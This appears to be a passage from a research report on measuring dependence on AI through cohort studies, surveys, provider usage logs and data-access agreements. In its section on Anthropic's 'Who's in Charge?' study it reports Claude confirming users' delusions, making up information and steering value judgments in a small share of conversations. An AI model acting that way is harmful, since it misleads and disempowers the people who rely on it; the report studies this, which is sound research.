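The firm survey has another limit for research on dependence. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) explains that each firm reports every 12 weeks for a year. That gives four or five responses per firm before other firms replace it. Although the survey can track national adoption for decades, a year is too short to follow one firm from adopting its first AI system to dismissing the last employee who could work without it.

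### Children who grow up with AI

The longest study anyone has announced is a 100-year cohort study, described in *The AI Century Study* by the American Institutes for Research (AIR). AIR, a nonprofit research organization, is launching the study with its own money. It will start with the first generation of American children to grow up with AI, along with their families, and include places with very different access to technology. AIR plans repeated surveys and interviews, and wants to add education, employment and health records where appropriate. The outcomes of interest include cognition, learning, health, skills, careers and civic life.

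This study is still at the planning stage. In its description, AIR refers to data collection as yet to begin and gives no sample size. Teal advertised for someone to lead the work in *Project Director, AI Century Study*.

The study is deliberately non-experimental, so AIR will not give AI to some children and withhold it from others. Withholding it for years would be hard to justify and even harder to enforce. But this design leaves the study without an unexposed group, which limits what researchers can conclude about skill.

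Measuring the same people repeatedly helps researchers judge whether AI use caused a difference in skill. Suppose 16-year-olds write an essay without AI, and heavy users of AI score 55 on average while light users score 62. Heavy use may have weakened students' writing, or weaker writers may have turned to AI because they found writing hard. If the heavy users had already scored 7 points lower at age 10, before they used AI much, AI use probably didn't cause the later gap. If the two groups scored the same at 10 and the gap grew as their use diverged, AI becomes a more plausible cause, though families that allow heavy use may differ in other ways whose effects grow each year.

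Suppose that schools stop setting essays as homework because they can't tell who wrote them, and that every child's score drops by 8 points. Light users lose as much as heavy users, so no comparison within the cohort reveals the loss. This is the missing intercept problem again, and a larger sample or another fifty years of data would not solve it.

Earlier generations can supply part of the comparison. Researchers could give today's children the same tests that children took in 2015, under the same conditions. The difference in scores would include any effect AI has had on everyone, but also the effects of the pandemic, phones and curriculum changes since then. Older siblings would share many of a child's family circumstances, but they also grew up in different years. A better comparison would be possible if neighbouring school districts adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated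 to their pupils. AIR could use these differences in timing without arranging them, provided it sampled enough children in each district and ran its baseline tests before the districts adopted AI.

An American government cohort may be better placed to make the comparison with earlier years. Experts advising the Bureau of Labor Statistics on a new national youth cohort recommended starting with groups aged 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21. In this "accelerated longitudinal design", researchers can compare the children who start at 9 with the group that started at 12, once the younger children reach that age three years later. This helps to separate the effect of getting older from the effect of living in a later year. The design would also include people who did most of their schooling without ChatGPT, who are hard to find in a cohort of young children. Someone who is 21 in 2026 was about 17 when ChatGPT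 appeared.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes asking that cohort whether they use AI, how much, and what difference they think it makes. It warns that the questionnaire is already being designed, so additions are urgent. I would prioritize a short unassisted task over the question on perceived effects, because participants can describe their AI use again next year, but their performance at 15 can't be measured later.

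Any cohort study this long also loses people. If 3% of the remaining participants drop out each year, 54% are left after 20 years and only 22% after 50. Administrative records like Denmark's fill some of the gaps because they continue for people who no longer answer surveys. But they can't replace the tests those people miss, and the families who leave are unlikely to be typical.

Even a perfect cohort study would reveal only part of how society depends on AI. It could show that people born in 2020 write worse without AI at 30 than earlier generations did at that age, but not whether the benefits office that employs them still has anyone who can teach them.

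### The missing panel of institutions

To study how institutions depend on AI, researchers would need a panel of agencies, hospitals, courts and schools. No such panel seems to measure this dependence. Humlum and Vestergaard come close in some respects, since they sampled workplaces, included public ones and asked about employers' AI policies. But they surveyed individual employees and didn't ask what the workplace could still do without AI.

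Governments already collect some of the data such a panel would need. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and the Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms. Personnel offices record who works where, and auditors regularly inspect how agencies do their jobs.

| Existing record | What it typically contains | What is missing for a study of dependence |
|---|---|---|
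| AI inventory | The system's purpose, the agency that uses it, and whether it is a pilot or in full operation | The share of cases it handles, and whether anyone still does them by hand |
| Staffing records | Occupation, grade, length of service, hires and departures | Who has done the task without AI, and how recently |
| Audit reports | Errors, delays and weak controls in selected programs | The same measurements in the same offices every few years |
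| Continuity plans | How to restore computer systems after a failure, and sometimes a manual procedure | Whether staff have tried the manual procedure, and how much work they got through |

The last column is mostly about fallback capacity, and I know of no government that routinely collects data on this. For the benefits office, the data would include how many caseworkers wrote a complete letter without AI in the past month, and how many claims the office decided on the last day the system was down. Researchers would also want to know whether the training course still runs, when the office last rehearsed working by hand, and how long it would take to hire and train enough people to work that way permanently. Managers could answer some of these questions from memory, but others require a test.

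Linking the existing records would be useful even without these additions. If an office's experienced staff declined two years after an AI system entered full operation, researchers would have a good reason to visit. But the records describe different units. An inventory may list a system once for an entire department, while personnel files refer to job locations and an audit covers a program that spans several offices. Denmark can link people and employers because its registers use common identifiers. To link AI systems to offices in the same way, a government would have to put an office identifier in the inventory.

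Institutions also don't keep a stable identity the way people do. A ministry can merge two benefits offices, rename the result and move appeals to another city, and a panel that follows the office loses its record at that point. It would be better to follow a function, such as deciding housing benefit claims for a given district, through whichever office performs it. Reversibility also has to be judged function by function, because an agency may be able to return to human drafting within a week and still have no one left who can detect fraud without AI.

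### What statistical agencies plan to ask

Several American agencies proposed new questions on AI in 2026. The Census Bureau wants to add three to the regular questionnaire of its firm survey, according to *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), a summary by the training company Learn Laws. They cover generative AI use, AI's effect on the number of employees, and its effect on new employees. The last question would help explain the missing trainees, because firms could report any link to AI themselves. But to save time, the bureau would ask these questions only of firms that currently use AI. It would therefore miss firms that had given AI up and firms that had stopped hiring because they expected to buy AI next year. The survey also leaves out government agencies, because it covers only businesses.

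The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) has proposed adding questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey, in which people report how they spent a day, and invited comments until 8 September. FedScoop reports that the questions would run for two years from January 2027 and would be the first in a federal survey to connect AI use with a detailed record of people's activities. They could show, for instance, whether people who use AI at work spend less time on some tasks. But the survey interviews each person only once, so it can't show how a person changes over time.

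In a U.S. Senate letter, legislators also urged both agencies to add AI questions to existing surveys and link data across agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding three monthly questions to the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households and provides the official unemployment rate. The questions would establish who uses AI at work and how often. None of the proposals described here includes a question about what would happen if the AI stopped.

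A household survey from March 2026 came closer by asking people who had used AI at work how many more hours they would have needed without it. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that a quarter said less than one hour and 31% said one or two. An extra answer, "I could not have done it", would show how often people could not have finished the work at all without AI.

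A survey of institutions would ask each manager how many of a normal day's claims the staff could decide if the drafting system failed tomorrow. Managers may guess badly, as the developers in METR's study did about their own speed. A statistics office could ask a few randomly chosen offices to work without the system for a day, compare the results with their managers' guesses, and use the difference to correct the other managers' answers.

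## Usage records held by AI companies

Surveys depend on what managers and workers remember about their use of AI, but a provider can record that use directly because every request passes through its systems. The company behind the benefits office's drafting tool could count how many letters each account drafted last Tuesday and how often the caseworker asked for changes. It could also check whether she now gives the tool work that she did herself a year ago.

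AI companies' usage records can be very detailed. Anthropic (2026) tracks the use of its Claude models by the hour, and found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. But a provider often has to guess who is asking. Anthropic infers occupations from the tasks people bring, so a law student who asked Claude to draft a letter refusing someone benefits would look like a caseworker.

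### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, is the most ambitious attempt to find harm of this kind in usage records. It draws on a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations for them. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as routine coding, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on several scales and summarized what had happened. Software then grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group so the researchers could study patterns.

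In the paper's terms, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom show what someone's real values are, so the researchers mostly measured *situational disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could lead to any of these outcomes. For example, a conversation has this potential if a user asks Claude whether her partner is a bad person and accepts the answer, even if she would have reached the same conclusion alone.

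Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software development. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting having sent a message Claude wrote. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret something may never return to tell Claude.

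The severe rates are less precise than they look. The researchers checked the classifier against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. It gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. But 0.076% of the sample is only about 1,140 conversations. If the classifier wrongly rated 1 in 200 of the screened conversations as severe, about half of those 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations can't detect an error that rare. Some errors are visible in the results, where a scale meant to find users who treat Claude as their master also picked up users who made Claude call *them* master.

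The study measures disempowerment rather than dependence as defined here. Someone fully able to write a letter can still be disempowered if she sends one that misrepresents her. The paper also doesn't count a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Its example of a loss that isn't disempowering is sailors navigating by GPS and no longer by the stars.

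One of the study's scales covers "reliance and dependency". Its severe level is for users who can't function without AI, and the examples include people who ask whether to shower or eat first. According to The Biggish, a news site, about 1 in 2,500 conversations reached this level. But the rating depends on what users reveal about themselves, so someone who calmly delegates every letter and never mentions it would probably score "none". The first screening step removes more relevant cases, because its instructions exclude purely technical work, including data analysis. If the Finnish accountants had delegated their depreciation calculations to Claude, the study would probably have discarded those conversations without anyone checking whether the accountants could still do the calculations themselves.

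### Why the rate might have risen

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, but it stores those that users rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down for longer. To look further back, researchers used 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025.

A change in definitions can't explain this, because the researchers applied the same classifier and instructions to every month. But the cause could be a change in the conversations that has little to do with disempowerment, such as greater length. The researchers instructed the classifier to look for repeated instances and cumulative effects, so more conversations would qualify if people began to have longer ones. Comparing conversations of equal length would show how much length matters.

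A shift in topics explains at most part of the rise. Mental health, relationships and other high-risk subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects.

Newer models are a plausible cause, since Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before the sharpest increase. But the rate climbed over several months, and a new model should have changed it more abruptly. Researchers could test this by giving old and new models the same opening messages, or by comparing conversations that different models handled in the same week. In the second test, they would have to account for how people who choose the most capable model may differ from other users.

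The hardest explanation to rule out is a change in who gives ratings and why. As Claude improved at coding, fewer people may have clicked thumbs down over broken code, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the remaining ratings. The paper's monthly figures allow a rough check. Thumbs up rose from 75.7% to 83.6% of ratings. If the number of thumbs up stayed the same and only complaints about unrelated failures disappeared, total ratings would have fallen by about 9%, and the share of worrying conversations would have risen by about a tenth (from 5% to 5.5%, for example). That is probably too little to explain what the paper calls a sharp increase. But people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to rate it.

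Rated conversations are unusual. The small screening model kept about 22% of a sample of them, compared with about 7% of ordinary conversations. The researchers analyzed each conversation separately and did not follow the same accounts from month to month, so they could not learn whether individual users changed.

Users often seem to like these conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average on all three measures. The share was below average when users regretted an action, but still above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief, perhaps because they didn't know it was false.

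Part of this pattern could come from timing, since both approval and disempowerment potential rose over the year. Suppose worrying conversations rise from 2% of the total in the first half of the year to 6% in the second, while approval of all conversations, worrying or not, rises from 75% to 83%. Over the whole year, worrying conversations then get 81% thumbs up and the average conversation 79%, although users never preferred them. The paper reports the same pattern in every subject area, but ruling out timing would take a comparison within each month. Even if users did prefer worrying conversations, their ratings would show only how they felt at the time, and a caseworker might give a thumbs up to every draft that saves her from thinking about a file.

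### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for, divides conversations into automation and augmentation. In Anthropic's June 2026 edition, a conversation counts as automated if the user gives Claude a task with little or no further input ("translate this document") or only sends back corrections ("make it more casual"). Augmentation is collaboration, in which Claude complements what the user does. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025.

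Automation describes how people hand over a task, and someone who could easily do the task alone may hand it over in the same way as someone who couldn't. Delegation varies by product too. The June edition also rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude work through long tasks on its own, than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's other main products. About two thirds of this gap arises because people delegate more of the same kind of task. For example, the typical conversation for writing a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. A study that followed only chat would miss the people who had moved their most heavily delegated work elsewhere.

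Each edition of the Index uses a separate sample, so the editions don't form a panel. The January 2026 edition used conversations from November 2025, 2 million of them according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) took a new sample from 5 to 12 February. For the June edition, it switched to sampling conversations every day, which shows seasonal patterns and sudden changes much better but still doesn't show how any one person changes.

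The Anthropic Economic Index has the same weakness as the German campus survey, although its samples are much larger. Anthropic says that its early users were highly technical and that its newest users bring tasks from lower-paid work, so any trend in automation mixes changes in people's habits with changes in who uses Claude. The Index also samples conversations rather than users, so someone who has 200 conversations a month counts 200 times as much as someone who has one.

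Comparing new users with long-standing ones doesn't solve the problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports from the March edition that people get better results the longer they have used Claude. They may have learned to use it well, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using it, so that the long-standing users are the ones who were successful.

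A provider could group its users by the month they joined and follow each group, but it would have to keep counting the people who leave. Suppose 100 people join in January, half of whom send 10 messages a month and half 50, for an average of 30. A year later, 40 of the light users have quit and everyone else behaves as before. The average among those who remain is now 43, which looks like growing reliance, but the average across the original 100 people has fallen to 26.

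A randomized trial offers a better comparison. *Who's in Charge?* cites work on ChatGPT by Phang and colleagues (2025), who combined an analysis of usage with a trial of how AI use affects emotional well-being. This combination would suit a study of dependence if the researchers also tested what participants could do without AI.

For the June edition of the Index, Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to as many as 20 of their recent sessions each. Of these users, 68% said they learned more with AI, and people who automated most of their sessions said so about as often as people who automated few. Anthropic acknowledges that these self-assessments "do not rule out skill erosion". It left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, which would exclude most people who had recently given Claude up. The company plans to run the survey monthly, which would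 start a panel if it asks the same people each time.

### What the records leave out

The most serious omission is how well people work without AI, since a provider records work only while people are using its AI. If a caseworker writes ten letters without AI on Friday, the provider records no activity from her that day, just as it would if she were on holiday.

A fall in use is just as ambiguous. A user whose activity drops may have gone back to writing her own letters, or her office may have bought a competing product. She may also use one AI system at work and another on her phone, so each company sees only part of her reliance. People who stop using AI are especially valuable for research on reversibility because they could show how long it takes to manage without it again, but the company's records of them end when they stop.

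Usage records also don't show how an organization changes around the AI. In late 2026, Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 American companies that use Claude. About two thirds said AI had led them to hire fewer people than they otherwise would have, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. HeadTopics, a Japanese news aggregator, describes a law firm in the study where Claude had begun to write first drafts, leaving junior lawyers fewer chances to learn by drafting. The firm responded by having junior and senior lawyers correct the drafts together. At another firm, junior lawyers might forward the drafts without correcting them, and the provider's usage records would look much the same.

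### One worker, two explanations

Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office has used the same AI system for two years, and the provider has a complete record of it. She could have become much better at her job or much more dependent on the AI:

| Change in her record over two years | If her skill is growing | If her dependence is growing |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts rise from 20 to 80 a month | She delegates the simple letters and spends the time on difficult claims | She no longer feels able to start a letter herself |
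| Messages per draft fall from 6 to 1 | She knows the file and gives complete instructions at once | She accepts whatever comes back |
| Questions about the benefit rules fall from 15 a month to none | She has learned the rules | She leaves the rules to the AI |
| Time between a draft and her next request falls from 9 minutes to 3 | She knows where the errors usually are | She has stopped looking for them |

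The Index's categories wouldn't help to tell the two explanations apart, because they would class both her early use (an instruction followed by five corrections) and her current use (a single instruction) as automation.

A short test without AI would separate the two explanations. Suppose she got 17 of 20 letters right before the office bought the system. If she now gets 19 right, the left-hand explanation fits, and if she gets 12, the right-hand one does. The researchers could also give her a few drafts with deliberate errors to see whether her three minutes are enough to find them. Neither test requires anyone to read her conversations.

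### Linking use to outcomes

An AI company can compare its own employees' use of AI with their output. Anthropic's researchers followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Financial Express reports in *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* that the study compared 192 engineers who took up coding agents with 74 who didn't during the same period.

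The Index lacks this kind of link, but the outcome here is the amount of code people produce with AI, which can't show whether the 192 engineers would now write worse code without it. The other 74 are also an imperfect comparison group, because engineers at an AI company who haven't adopted coding agents probably differ from their colleagues in other ways. Anthropic still has a rare opportunity to give these 74 engineers a short programming test without AI now, and repeat it after some of them have adopted agents.

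Researchers outside the provider would need people's consent to combine their usage records with test results and employment data. They could use a monthly summary for each person instead of the conversations. It could give the number of sessions, the types of task, the share of each type that the person delegated, and how often they asked for an explanation or a finished answer. This would replace some of the self-reports that earlier studies had to rely on. Liu and colleagues, for example, asked participants in their fraction test how they had used the AI.

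Researchers could use such summaries and a yearly test to check Huang and Vishnoi's prediction that early reliance affects later skill among people who start out equally skilled. The records would also improve studies of outages, because the provider knows when its service failed and how heavily each participant had used it in the month before. Employers could supply the number of claims each participant completed on the day of the outage.

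People who agree to share their records may use AI differently from those who refuse. The provider could check this by publishing average use for both groups without identifying anyone, much as Humlum and Vestergaard used the Danish registers to compare people who answered their survey with people who didn't. Participants would also have to report which other AI products they use, or let several providers contribute data.

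Anthropic's (2026) open research questions include how to detect a decline in critical thinking and what tools could let outsiders study real-world AI use. Whatever contracts or laws eventually govern outsiders' access to usage records, the summaries have to begin before the provider deletes the underlying conversations. A caseworker who joins the study in 2028 can't supply a record of her AI use in 2026 if the provider kept it for only a few months.

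## Terms of access to firms, agencies and AI providers

A caseworker can agree to take a drafting test every spring and to let researchers see how she uses AI, but the study also needs permission and records that she can't provide. Her office decides whether she can take the test during working hours, the ministry controls the case files, and the AI provider holds the logs. Any of the three can stop the study by refusing, and each will have many chances to do so over ten years.

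### What each partner controls

| Partner | What it controls | What it could gain | What it fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private employer | Work records, personnel data and access to staff | A comparison with similar firms, and early warning of disappearing skills | Leaked trade secrets, anxious staff, and a supplier that learns the firm can't leave |
| Public agency | Case files, and the legal authority to change how staff decide cases | A tested fallback, and evidence for auditors and budget requests | Breaches of confidentiality, bad press, and claimants who cite the findings in appeals |
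| Provider | Usage logs, the dates of model changes, and the ability to vary the product for some users | Research that outsiders believe, and knowledge of what happens to its drafts after customers copy them | Bad headlines, privacy breaches, and rivals who learn from its data |

If an AI provider learns from a study that a firm would need a year to return to manual work, it could raise its price at the next renewal with little risk of losing the firm's business. The firm may therefore want researchers to use the provider's logs without showing the provider the results.

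A public agency has to decide claims on time, so if researchers want half the caseworkers to work without AI for a month, someone with legal authority has to accept that some claimants may wait longer. But a ministry can enroll thirty offices with one decision, whereas researchers have to persuade firms one at a time.

Providers already share some data on their own terms. Anthropic plans to publish more detailed figures from its Economic Index, and it offers outsiders funded four-month fellowships with mentors from its research institute. Four months may be enough to produce a good paper on usage, but it is too short to track how people's skills change. Anthropic also decides what information leaves the company.

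### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election studies

The best-documented attempt at a deeper partnership comes from social media. Facebook (2020), now Meta, announced that it would work with outside academics to study its effects on that year's US election. It promised independence, transparency and the consent of participants. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the academic team and chose its 15 other members.

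The partnership allowed experiments that outside researchers could not have run alone. For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the election. With 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, they found no detectable effect on turnout, polarization or their other main outcomes.

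Meta paid for the research, recruited most of the participants and collected the data from its platforms. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, ran the questionnaires. Meta's researchers wrote the code that turned raw records into usable data and did most of the first analyses. The academics, who took no money from Meta, checked the code, repeated analyses on anonymized data where they could, and wrote the papers.

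Each paper's core authors were all academics and had the final say over the analysis plan and the text. The team registered its plans before the experiments began. Meta could read the papers before publication, but it could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information and could not block a result.

These are strong publication rights, and Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the academics as fully independent. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, spent more than 500 hours observing the project as its rapporteur, with access to its meetings and documents. He told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the studies were trustworthy but should not be a model for others. The academics had what he called "independence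 by permission", because Meta paid for the work, held the raw data and could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Meta also wouldn't let them invent new features to test.

Meta's control over the data could also leave outside researchers unaware of what they could request. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One group of academics had wanted data on who follows whom, and Meta had refused. After the journal accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used network data, since another group on the project was working with a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other. The same could easily happen in a study of dependence if, for example, a provider recorded how long users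 look at a draft before copying it and researchers didn't know to ask for that data.

Meta also influenced which papers came first. Its researchers recommended starting with the feed experiments, which they expected to show small effects. That order was convenient for Meta, but the academics also had reasons to agree, because experiments are quicker to analyze and easier to publish.

Even so, the work was slow. The first four papers appeared in July 2023, almost three years after the election, and the journal accepted the paper on political ads only in September 2025. An AI provider would have replaced the model under study several times in those years.

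### A feed that changed during the experiment

One of the first papers, by Andrew Guess and others, compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, which seemed to show that the algorithm was not spreading misinformation.

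Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment to push down untrustworthy news around the election. Guess's paper did not report them. In a separate data set from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the months after the election.

As a rough calculation, suppose the changes cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% from election day, 3 November, until the experiment ended, and didn't affect the chronological feed. The ordinary algorithm would then have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41%, so the finding would be weaker but still hold. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the timing and effects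 of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta maintains that it was forthcoming. The original authors replied that their results applied only to the algorithm in use at the time. A public announcement is evidently not enough unless someone is responsible for adding it to the study's records.

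The argument later widened to include the measurements. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, rejected the charge that the academics had let their industry partners control how they coded variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answers that findings are hard to replicate when academics rely on a platform's classifiers. Both could be right, since academics can choose freely among a company's categories without being able to check how the company assigns items to them. A study of AI use would face the same problem if it relied on the provider's software to identify which conversations count as delegation.

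### Why airlines share their records

Airlines and their staff share more embarrassing information than most employers would consider sharing. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and others to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. People in the industry doubted that anyone would confess to the agency that could suspend their license. Since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which has no power over pilots and removes names and other identifying details before it releases a report. The FAA generally does not penalize an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

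Many airlines also analyze recordings from ordinary flights, for example to find approaches that were too fast. Often only a "gatekeeper", typically from the pilots' union, can look up who was flying. Since 2007 American airlines have pooled this data in a program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, is the *neutral custodian*, holding data for parties that don't fully trust one another and releasing only what they have agreed to. An airline can compare itself with the industry but can't look up a named competitor.

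These arrangements work partly because everyone involved fears a crash. A crash is public and can frighten passengers away from every airline, so airlines have little to gain from hiding a hazard that their competitors also face. The regulator can also waive a penalty in exchange for candor.

Dependence on AI causes no accident until the AI fails, and perhaps not even then. Regulators do not fine firms for losing the ability to do their own accounts, so there is no penalty to waive in return for access. AI providers compete for heavy use, which may be what the researchers want to examine. A software company may regard its way of working with AI as a competitive advantage.

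The aviation model should transfer better to public agencies. Benefits offices don't compete for claimants, many of them use the same software, and one ministry could promise all of them that it won't use test results to cut budgets or discipline staff. The promise would need legal backing. American regulations let the FAA withhold safety information that airlines submit voluntarily, even when someone requests it under freedom-of-information law. Without similar protection, a benefits office that volunteered for a study might have to release its results to anyone who requested them.

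### One company's records

Private employers sometimes open their records without any such protection. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before merging it.) The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis or the writing, and the research agreement keeps its name secret.

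He and colleagues received the history of 196,212 pull requests, monthly logs of each developer's AI use, and anonymized job titles for most current employees. They could therefore date each person's first use of AI and make a difference-in-differences comparison with developers whose use did not change in the same months.

Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers' main estimate of AI's contribution is smaller, at 1.46 times. It combines a jump of about 12% when someone starts using AI with a larger gain that grows with use. But when the researchers compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, the average gain fell from 42% to between 14% and 18% and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

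For research on dependence, the review records are more useful than the company's official metric, merged pull requests, which showed only success. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers learn a code base partly by reviewing it, so fewer of them may now know the code well enough to repair it without AI.

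Nobody can confirm from the records that any developer lost skill. By April 2026 about 90% of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label, so there was little unassisted work to observe, and nobody tested the developers. The logs also don't record which model a developer used. The researchers tried to separate the effects of three model releases from the general rise in AI use, but when they repeated the calculation for a made-up release in August 2025, the estimated effect was as large as for the real ones.

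Data from this company, however detailed, cannot show what happens elsewhere. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were concentrated, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound. Training, budgets and review policy were the same for everyone there, so researchers can estimate their effects only by comparing companies.

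Researchers can study public code without negotiating access, but it gives them less information about AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI-related repositories from 224 organizations. The review rate for pull requests without traces of AI stayed at about 80%, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 points lower. By the end of the period studied, the analysis could trace AI in only 17% of pull requests. That figure is a minimum for AI use, because the analysis had no tool logs to identify use that left no trace.

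In both studies, reviewers apparently didn't single out AI code for less attention. The gap in *Comprehension Audits* disappears once the analysis weights by contributor, and at He's company, pull requests with the AI label were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. It seems more likely that people who produce a lot of code with AI, or whole organizations, are moving to less human review of all code. Finding out whether the change comes from individuals or organizations would take records like He's from dozens of companies, including some that use AI reluctantly.

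### What researchers can demand by law

Article 40(4) of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives vetted researchers a right to internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, even if the company would rather not share it. Researchers apply to a national regulator, show that they belong to a research organization and are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and commit to protecting the data and publishing the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the company the request. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

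On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the first time the law had been applied to an AI assistant. ChatGPT has to comply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* explains that the Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, above the designation threshold of 45 million.

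Much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search, and it is unclear whether researchers can demand data about those uses. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the designation doesn't appear to separate search from chat. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but nobody has tested this yet. Article 40(12) also lets researchers without formal vetting collect publicly accessible data, but this is less useful for studying ChatGPT than a social network because conversations with ChatGPT are mostly private.

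The purpose of a request also matters, because Article 40(4) covers research on "systemic risks". These include harm to minors, well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security, but the loss of professional skills is not listed. A team studying teenagers who can't make decisions without ChatGPT could probably argue that its work concerns well-being. A team studying caseworkers would have more difficulty, and the caseworkers' drafting tool is probably a separate business product that the designation doesn't cover.

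Researchers also can't use Article 40 to make a company switch off its AI for an experiment, and they can't count on access lasting through a ten-year program. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* notes that the Commission can revoke a designation if a service stays below 45 million users for a year. Still, Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using the procedure to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

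Researchers elsewhere have weaker rights of access. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a scheme for researchers to access data about online safety, but does not itself grant that access. In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act was still a proposal when Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024, and Congress does not appear to have passed it since. American researchers therefore depend mostly on voluntary agreements.

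European data protection law offers a simpler route: anyone can request a copy of their personal data from a company of any size and pass it to researchers. This suits a panel of consenting participants, though many won't make the request, and it is harder with work accounts because the employer usually controls the data. Researchers can also get some agency records through freedom-of-information laws, but none of these laws gives them the right to test an employee.

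### An agreement for ten years

A research program would need separate agreements with employers, agencies and providers. Public agencies have the most bargaining power over providers. A researcher can only ask a provider for a monthly usage summary, but a ministry that buys drafting software for thirty offices can make one a condition of purchase.

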